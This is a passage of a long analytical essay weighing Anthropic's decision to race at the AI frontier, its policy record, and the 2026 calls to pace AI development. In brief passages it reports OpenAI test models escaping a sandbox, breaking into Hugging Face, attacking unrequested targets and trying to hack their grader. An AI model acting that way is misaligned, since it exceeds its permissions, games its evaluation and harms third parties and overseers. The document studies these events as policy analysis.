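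Rivals' statements do not fit Karnofsky's description very well. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that when Amodei called for a slower pace that September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

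Statements like these are easy to make, and Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. Altman made a more substantial commitment by ruling out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year, which he called "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

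DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* observes that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on the other companies and on governments. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to make such proposals. Karnofsky was probably too pessimistic about what his rivals wanted, or at least about what they would want a year later, after their AI agents had begun breaking into other organisations' computers. But he may still have been right about the effect of leaving, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that stops alone doesn't persuade the others to stop.

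Leaving the race could also warn others of the danger. Karnofsky has said, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic, that he would want to stop if an AI was capable of unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to cause it. If the signs were ambiguous, he would ask what stopping could achieve. Announcing the decision to stop might frighten governments into serious regulation, or people might laugh at it and carry on. The payoffs above don't include how a government might respond, so they omit what might be the best reason for a leading company to quit.

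### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race at OpenAI?

Critics trace the harm back to before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how steadily language models improve as developers give them more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2.

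According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Microsoft was about to supply the company with ten thousand advanced chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get well ahead of everyone else, delay the release and use the time to make the model safe. But OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so it lost much of the time for safety work that was meant to justify training the model so quickly.

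Hao's reporting gives some reason to doubt the usual defence, that someone else would soon have built such a model. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, but Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders were not interested. Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many. These companies changed course only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

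Their indifference also suggests that GPT-3 did not start the race by itself. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI well over a year before ChatGPT came out. They had helped create its main ingredients, including the method of training models on people's judgements, which Amodei and others published in 2017, but they did not decide to launch it. Others at OpenAI were also enthusiastic about scale. Alec Radford had built the first GPT, Ilya Sutskever wanted to test how far such models could grow, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Without Amodei's group, OpenAI would probably still have built something like GPT-3, but later. A delay of a year or so seems plausible, but nobody has a good way of measuring it.

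Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, has defended the early push with an argument about "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, someone can later scale up very suddenly, leaving society less time to adapt. Christiano thought in hindsight that avoiding this was worth more than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that training larger models increases demand for chips, which leads manufacturers to make more. The critics seem to be right, since OpenAI's success led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to produce more chips. Christiano's argument is also suspiciously convenient, because almost anyone who wanted to move quickly could use it.

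At least one Anthropic employee accepts part of this criticism. Shortly before joining the company, Carlsmith wrote that its researchers had played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities", and gave Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example.

### From holding back to leading

Anthropic held back its first Claude model, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. It began selling Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic said at the time that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed, and that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

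The following month, the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that it planned a model ten times more capable than the best AI then available, and would need to spend a billion dollars over 18 months. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks", and it has often led the field since.

Some early supporters thought Anthropic had ruled this out. Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that it was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an EA Forum post about a later model. The writer Gwern Branwen came away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only the second-best. The post notes that Anthropic never made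 a hard public commitment, and criticises the company for failing to clear up the confusion.

Anthropic employees have replied that holding back was never an explicit policy, only the company's priority at the time. One participant in a discussion of the post *Anthropic AI made the right call* concluded that Anthropic had not broken its commitments on releasing models. But the participant mostly believed that senior staff had privately led people in AI safety to expect the company to stay at or behind the frontier.

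Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic's reluctance was genuine, since the company took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, but that this reluctance could always be overridden. He distinguishes this from breaking a promise, but accepts that the impression Anthropic gave probably earned it credibility with safety-minded people and investors. He says that if Anthropic did make a promise and break it, people should trust its other safety commitments less.

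The distinction is fair, but it does not excuse the company's silence. Anthropic could have told Moskovitz and everyone else that its plans had changed, and why. One reason might have been that holding Claude back had achieved little, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. But that release is weak evidence that rivals would ignore a withdrawal, because Anthropic was then a small company with no released product, and its restraint gave OpenAI little reason to change its plans.

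Amodei's broader reply is that Anthropic has "sought a middle way". He wrote in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He also said that he had recently become convinced of the need for more caution. The middle way is a sensible general position, but it could justify staying slightly behind the frontier as easily as leading it.

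### One choice or everyone's?

According to the argument from correlated choices, if many similar people are deciding whether to join or fund an AI company and reason in the same way, each should ask what would happen if they all chose alike. Someone who considers only their own choice can nearly always say that refusing would change very little.

Suppose a new AI company asks ten worried donors for money and needs any five to agree. Each donor can truthfully say that the company will get its money from the other nine. The company goes ahead if all ten think this way, but not if all ten refuse. Functional decision theory turns this idea into a general rule, which is to choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

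The argument came up in a dispute over early investment in Anthropic. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively about decision theory, said he had turned down a chance to invest. Jaan Tallinn, who did invest, agreed that investing could fairly be criticized under functional decision theory. He described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and noticed that Moskovitz was doing much the same.

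Dai had other reasons for refusing to invest. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction, or become biased in the company's favour. He doubts that people's choices are closely correlated, because people differ so much in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and their views about AI. He suspects that, for a typical human decision, the group of people who reason alike contains little more than copies of the same person in other possible universes. He therefore rejects the argument, though the man who did invest thinks it has some force.

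Tallinn defended his investment on other grounds. He said venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, because well-known AI founders raise money easily. He also argued that the investment would give him more to donate, and that his shares would be worth most if AI advanced quickly, which is when the world would most need his donations. He did not think it obvious that the world would have been better if he had declined. He conceded that investors known for their concern about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He also said he could not easily sell the shares, so the plan would work badly if dangerous AI arrived before he could turn them into donations.

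His point about venture capital is fairly convincing, since other companies founded by former OpenAI staff have raised money easily. He thinks Anthropic's founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. His money may therefore have affected what kind of company Anthropic was at first more than whether it existed.

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both think the argument from correlated choices does little to show that Anthropic should quit. The people most determined to race do not reason as they do, so quitting would not be part of any shared decision to stop. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes xAI would match Anthropic's restraint, but it doesn't cover the donors, founders and engineers who do share Karnofsky's worries. They read the same arguments, often know one another and regularly reach the same conclusion about joining Anthropic. Their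 choices look more closely related than Dai allows, at least for this decision.

The policy they share is also older than Anthropic. DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AI, and Tallinn was an early investor there too. Musk and Altman then helped start OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman. Each new company had a reasonable case for being safer than the one before, but all three became main competitors in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team usually raises the chance of disaster, however good its reasons for joining.

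DeepMind was never likely to remain the only company in the race, and one company alone controlling very powerful AI would have brought other dangers. Still, anyone who wants to found a fourth careful company should consider how often this reasoning has already persuaded people to start one.

### Carlsmith's verdict on Anthropic

In 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic and receiving its shares, Carlsmith wrote with unusual candor that the company was probably good for the world on balance. He thinks frontier companies are especially well placed to do certain useful things, such as publishing evidence about their models, supporting regulation, and putting large numbers of AI systems to work on safety research at the right moment. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he expects their value to outweigh its part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race. He feels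 worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

He notes that this comparison could be misleading unless it includes what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing when that would severely damage its business.

His other doubts are more serious. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He knows of no company with an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and thinks the only workable excuse for trying is that someone else would do it anyway. He warns that people can abuse this excuse when they really "want to be part of the action". There may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

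Carlsmith's conclusion is a considered guess. He does not quantify the good or the harm, and says he is less sure than he would like that the good is greater. He says new employees normally add to whatever a company is already doing, but safety researchers can be an exception. That exception does not apply to Anthropic's founders. Carlsmith would also have been willing to join a company that was harmful overall if his own work there did good.

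### Too many safety researchers in one company

Even if Anthropic does more good than harm, it may employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, a worry Carlsmith takes seriously. People who work together may come to think alike and miss the same dangers. Researchers elsewhere may hesitate to criticise a company where their friends work or where they hope to work. The field also becomes more exposed to one company's mistakes.

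The next safety researcher to join Anthropic may be more useful somewhere else. Someone who would be one of a hundred safety researchers there might be one of five at a careless company, or the only person in a government office who understands how these models work. Concentrating researchers at one company has advantages too, since they can learn from colleagues who work on similar problems. Carlsmith thought his own work, on Claude's character, suited him notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else, though he accepted that joining made the concentration worse.

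Samin points out that OpenAI once attracted many talented people because it was a non-profit, and argues that Anthropic now attracts them by talking about safety. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers later left, some for Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff also lost trust in their company, they would have to choose between staying and leaving to join or found another.

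## Influencing law and the industry's pace

If Karnofsky is right that AI companies cannot make the risk from AI really low without government policy, much of the case for leading one depends on what its leaders can persuade governments and rivals to do. Their best chance so far to persuade them came in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers.

### Why officials listen to chief executives

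In September 2026, President Trump invited the people who run AI companies to the White House because he wanted promises about AI safety. A campaigner from outside the industry might have given him better advice, but could not have promised how a company would test its next model.

Chief executives also have evidence that officials lack. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, is hostile to most AI regulation. Yet he told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said that if their unreleased models were scary enough, he supported their decision to slow down.

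A warning is also easier to believe when the speaker could lose something by giving it. In June 2026 Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models, including Anthropic's, whereas a campaigner asking for the same law would have no product at risk.

### Why the same warnings look self-serving

Anyone who warns that their product might soon be able to take over the internet is also telling investors that it is powerful. Amodei gave such a warning about two months before Anthropic listed its shares. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took it for a marketing ploy.

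Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and concluded that the whole thing was "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks explained such calls as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect its lead by holding back newer rivals.

Regulation can favor large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside safety test costs $5 million per model. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in AI sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. Amodei's proposal would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so most start-ups would be exempt. But it would apply to a company trying to catch up with Anthropic, which already does much of the required testing itself.

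Sacks also argued that the companies wanted to slow down because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. They probably have that motive, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the warning, because a company that fears such lawsuits presumably thinks an attack could happen.

Since motives are so hard to read, a company's record on particular laws is more informative.

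### Two California bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, to be able to shut the models down and to take care to prevent catastrophes. Early versions also created a new state agency and let the state's attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred. In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. It wanted them to drop the agency, and to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe rather than dictate precautions.

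Lawmakers removed the proposed agency from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

Anthropic helped to weaken SB 1047 and then gave it support too lukewarm to save it. A fair defence is that the original version had even less chance of becoming law. Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he still had mixed feelings about the bill. He thought that rules written before anyone understood the risks could easily miss the most important ones. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He said a fixed list of requirements could lead a company to put 95% of its compliance work into things that hardly matter.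 A legislature may take years to make the kind of revision that a company can make to its own policy fairly quickly.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before passing the bill. Anthropic endorsed it that September and supported transparency laws in New York and Illinois.

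Companies also try to influence who writes these laws. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stricter regulation.

### Treating AI models like aircraft

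By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought that transparency was enough. His essay that month compared AI models to aircraft, which an American manufacturer cannot sell until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved the design. Amodei wanted outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

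The government could block a model that failed, but only over these four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

This proposal resembles what Anthropic resisted in 2024, since it would let the state act before anyone was hurt. It would also restore the outside scrutiny that lawmakers removed from SB 53. Amodei explained the change by saying that the dangers had become definite enough to write rules about. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed security experts that year.

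That is a reasonable explanation, but it shows a drawback of waiting for evidence. Amodei himself worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. California would have had almost two years of practice by then if it had enacted SB 1047.

### The break-in and the employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

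On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the American government. It warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. It also pointed out that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development.

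The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz thought this was one reason so many people could sign it, since they didn't have to agree on how bad the danger was or whether the time to act had come. He counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication. He also saw the letter as strong evidence that many people inside the companies were terrified of what might come next.

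Some signatories run the companies, so calling it an employees' letter is slightly misleading. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence group among them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another AI company, signed the letter because it would establish "common knowledge". Many people can privately want a slower pace but say nothing because each assumes that the others disagree. Signing the same letter shows each of them that the others want it too.

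### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September reached far more people than the letter had. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press.

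Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, and none of his shares would have vested until six (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He could not profit from making Anthropic's models sound powerful, so his warning is hard to call a sales pitch. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

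Coxon criticized Anthropic's conduct less than the headlines suggested. Mint reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it might do as the pressure grew. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt obliged to race in case someone less careful won. The same reasoning is the main argument for founding Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called racing for this reason a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not decide on in its internal chats.

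### Amodei's three steps

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for wanting AI to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. He said this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

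He also explained why he had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, such as a 2023 open letter. Models at the time were too weak to deceive people or launch cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so extra time would be more useful now.

Amodei was careful to say that pacing did not mean halting. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

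1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its own staff have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Parts of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
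3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and work out how to verify them.

Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

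The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was the first. It never promised to slow down while others raced, which matters when judging its later conduct.

### Rivals agree and governments object

Among the rivals who quickly endorsed the essay, Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators "a great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and connected it to his proposal for a standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk expressed agreement in three words but made no commitment.

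The executives disagreed on some points. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported outside evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

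Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He then wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, America would lose the race to China. He wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety instead, according to WYSO, even though the companies were asking the government to act.

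China was no more receptive. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. In his June essay, Amodei wanted democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to their adversaries, and he still holds that position. A Chinese official could reasonably see his plan as a request that China accept limits proposed by the side denying it chips.

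The plan also led to a lawsuit. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Public statements alone are not strong evidence of such an agreement, but the suit shows why Amodei wanted legal protection before rivals discussed their pace. It also gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to one another at all.

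### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord sets out four layers of control for each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives reports from both.

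*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an evaluator it finds comfortable. It also sets no limit on the pace of AI. Trump had accepted something like Amodei's first step, but without the slowdown that step was meant to help verify.

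### What the companies have done since

Endorsements cost little, so it is worth separating them from actions.

| Company | What its leaders endorsed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower pace, embedded evaluators, binding law | Gave six METR staff employee-like access; signed the accord |
| OpenAI | Slower pace, embedded evaluators, federal standards | Paused training of one model for about two weeks; put off its stock market listing; signed the accord |
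| Google | Slower pace, a standards body | Signed the accord |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | Signed the accord |
| Microsoft | Outside evaluators | Attended the White House meeting without signing |

Google and xAI have mainly made another promise. OpenAI made a real sacrifice by pausing training, but it did so before Amodei's essay. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, after its agents had repeatedly behaved in unintended ways. OpenAI was also reportedly delaying its largest planned training run while it built new safeguards.

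Six evaluators from METR had begun work at Anthropic by mid-October, with company computers, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

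Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, but the companies still choose who reviews them.

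In a separate study published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI's help with the research. By its estimate, Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

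The study doesn't show that Anthropic broke its word. Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, METR's data ended only weeks after it, and Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone. But the finding does show how little pacing the first step involves, since an evaluator working inside a company can report that the company is accelerating but has no power to stop it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended heavy redactions by arguing that an exact account of what was speeding up the research would help others go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but it would apply to nearly any detailed evidence about the speed of AI research, and a government would need such evidence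 to set a limit.

### The leaked bill and the second essay

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates complained it was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which may be very hard to do before the catastrophe begins. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

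The draft looks weaker than Amodei's June essay, which proposed that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators. Anthropic may have thought a modest bill was more likely to pass. Still, lawmakers were reading the draft while the public read the essays, so the leak was some of the best evidence of what the company would settle for.

The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Under these, the law would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide a way to pace frontier AI more generally. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

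The essay was much clearer about state laws than the leaked bill was. It argued that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. Anthropic may have changed its position because of the criticism, or the draft may never have expressed what Amodei wanted. Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence than either essay.

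Amodei also admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy: the company can influence its rivals' safety practices more when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. He thought that the company's record justified the strategy overall, and that a company in second place could have some of the same influence. Mowshowitz argued that if Anthropic can set a good example from second place, it has less reason to be first. He also thinks that the standard Anthropic is racing towards is "still woefully inadequate". If so, getting rivals to follow does too little good to justify making AI arrive sooner.

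### Leaders, accidents or the public?

Amodei made much the same case twice in 2026. In June he asked for mandatory testing and a power to block releases, and no rival was quick to agree in public. When he repeated the case in September, his rivals endorsed him within hours. By then OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees had signed a letter, and Coxon's resignation had gone viral.

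The break-in was probably the main reason the industry moved when it did. Altman was already talking about pacing in July, and Gold reports that he linked it to the escaped models. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons. Coxon, who had little reason to flatter either company, thought such "warning shots" had made agreements between American companies more viable, according to The Free Press Journal.

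But the accident could have led only to better test environments. Some AI company leaders already had proposals ready when people became frightened enough to listen. Anthropic had said in June, before the break-in, that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI, and Hassabis had called for a standards body before Amodei's September essay.

Employees made it harder for their companies to stay quiet, because those who signed the letter included some of the people the companies most needed to keep. The employees' influence is difficult to separate from their leaders', since several leaders signed too. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came within a few days of each other, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. METR's work inside Anthropic had begun well before either.

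Public opinion may explain the accord better than anything the chief executives said. AI had become a major issue in an election year, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Voters in both parties were angry about data centres that used farmland and water and raised electricity bills. Barack Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on AI safety and jobs. These complaints gave Trump a reason to be seen acting on AI, though they had little to do with AI agents escaping human control. The evidence is circumstantial, and he may just have liked a deal that had no downside for him.

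Amodei's clearest contribution was to the content of the measures that followed. He proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, did so at Anthropic within about five weeks and got OpenAI to promise the same. The accord's requirement for outside evaluators is similar but weaker. An outside campaigner could have proposed embedded evaluators but couldn't have installed them at a company. However, Altman and Hassabis were moving in a similar direction, so another chief executive of Anthropic might well have joined them. The events of 2026 are better evidence that leaders can use a crisis than that an aligned leader was needed to do so.

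### Should executives set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, argues that it is a mistake to let an industry shape the rules that govern it, however good its leaders' intentions. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, and thinks better of him than of Altman or Musk. But almost none of the billions of people who will live with the results of decisions about AI had any part in choosing Amodei.

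Karpf argues on practical grounds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. He also thinks that embedded evaluators will not stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the officials who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those officials because the law requires it and they can face heavy fines.

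Karpf argues that money makes the problem worse. If evaluators sit beside Anthropic's staff and have the same skills but earn a fifth as much, he expects that they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, he assumes the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, whose accounts it approved until a huge fraud came to light. He would prefer the government to use its existing powers more aggressively and make companies pay for the harm they cause.

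The experience so far partly answers him. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News. Its November study led to an awkward headline for Anthropic two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. An auditor under Anthropic's control would probably have published the study at another time. But METR works inside the company only because Anthropic allows it, and nothing in these terms prevents METR's staff from taking better-paid jobs there later.

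Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is weaker. Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block AI models, and in his November essay he defended stricter state laws and companies' liability for harm. He had also written that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

The best reply to Karpf starts from the difference between restraining oneself and restraining others. Anthropic needs no mandate from voters to delay its own model or admit inspectors, just as a drug company may withdraw a medicine before a regulator orders it to. Executives who waited for the government that September would have done nothing, because the president was calling the danger a hoax. Executives can also propose laws without usurping anyone's authority, as long as elected officials also hear from others and make the decision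 themselves.

This reply does not apply to a private agreement among companies about how fast everyone will receive a technology that might cure diseases or cause disasters. Such an agreement should have public authority behind it, as Amodei partly recognises in his second step. The reply also does not excuse Anthropic for showing Congress a draft that the public saw only because someone leaked it. Executives who want to help write the rules could at least publish the text they ask lawmakers to pass.

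## How leaders' values can change

The formula for a leader's value includes q, the chance that the leader keeps their goals. A modest change in q could make a useful appointment harmful. Nobody has measured q for the head of an AI company. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how long effective altruists stay committed and from experiments on how money affects judgement.

### Telling drift from a change of mind

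Value drift is a change in a person's goals that their earlier self would have rejected. Suppose someone joins an AI company to slow the race, sees good evidence that one company can't slow it, and starts working on safety measures that rivals might copy. That person's goals haven't changed, whereas someone who no longer minds how fast the race goes has drifted. Outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart, because both have stopped trying to slow the company down.

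Three questions help to separate them.

- **Did the person predict the change?** Someone who wrote down in advance what would change their mind, and then saw it happen, has a good defence.
- **Does the change favour their interests?** Convenient conclusions are sometimes true, but they need more evidence than costly ones.
- **Would their earlier self accept the reasons?** The comparison should be with the person who first took the job. Otherwise ten small steps, each acceptable to the person who took the last one, can end somewhere the first person would have refused to go.

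Holden Karnofsky has grown more confident that Anthropic can compete without neglecting safety, and his case shows how hard it is to tell learning from drift. His reasons concern events that outsiders can partly check, and he would probably have accepted them before he changed his mind. But the change favoured his employer and his wife, who co-founded the company, and he described his earlier doubts only afterwards. The change looks somewhat more like learning than drift.

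People whose values have drifted are also poor judges of whether they have. A leader who ignored all new evidence would pass all three tests, so passing them doesn't show that a leader is right.

### How long altruists stay committed

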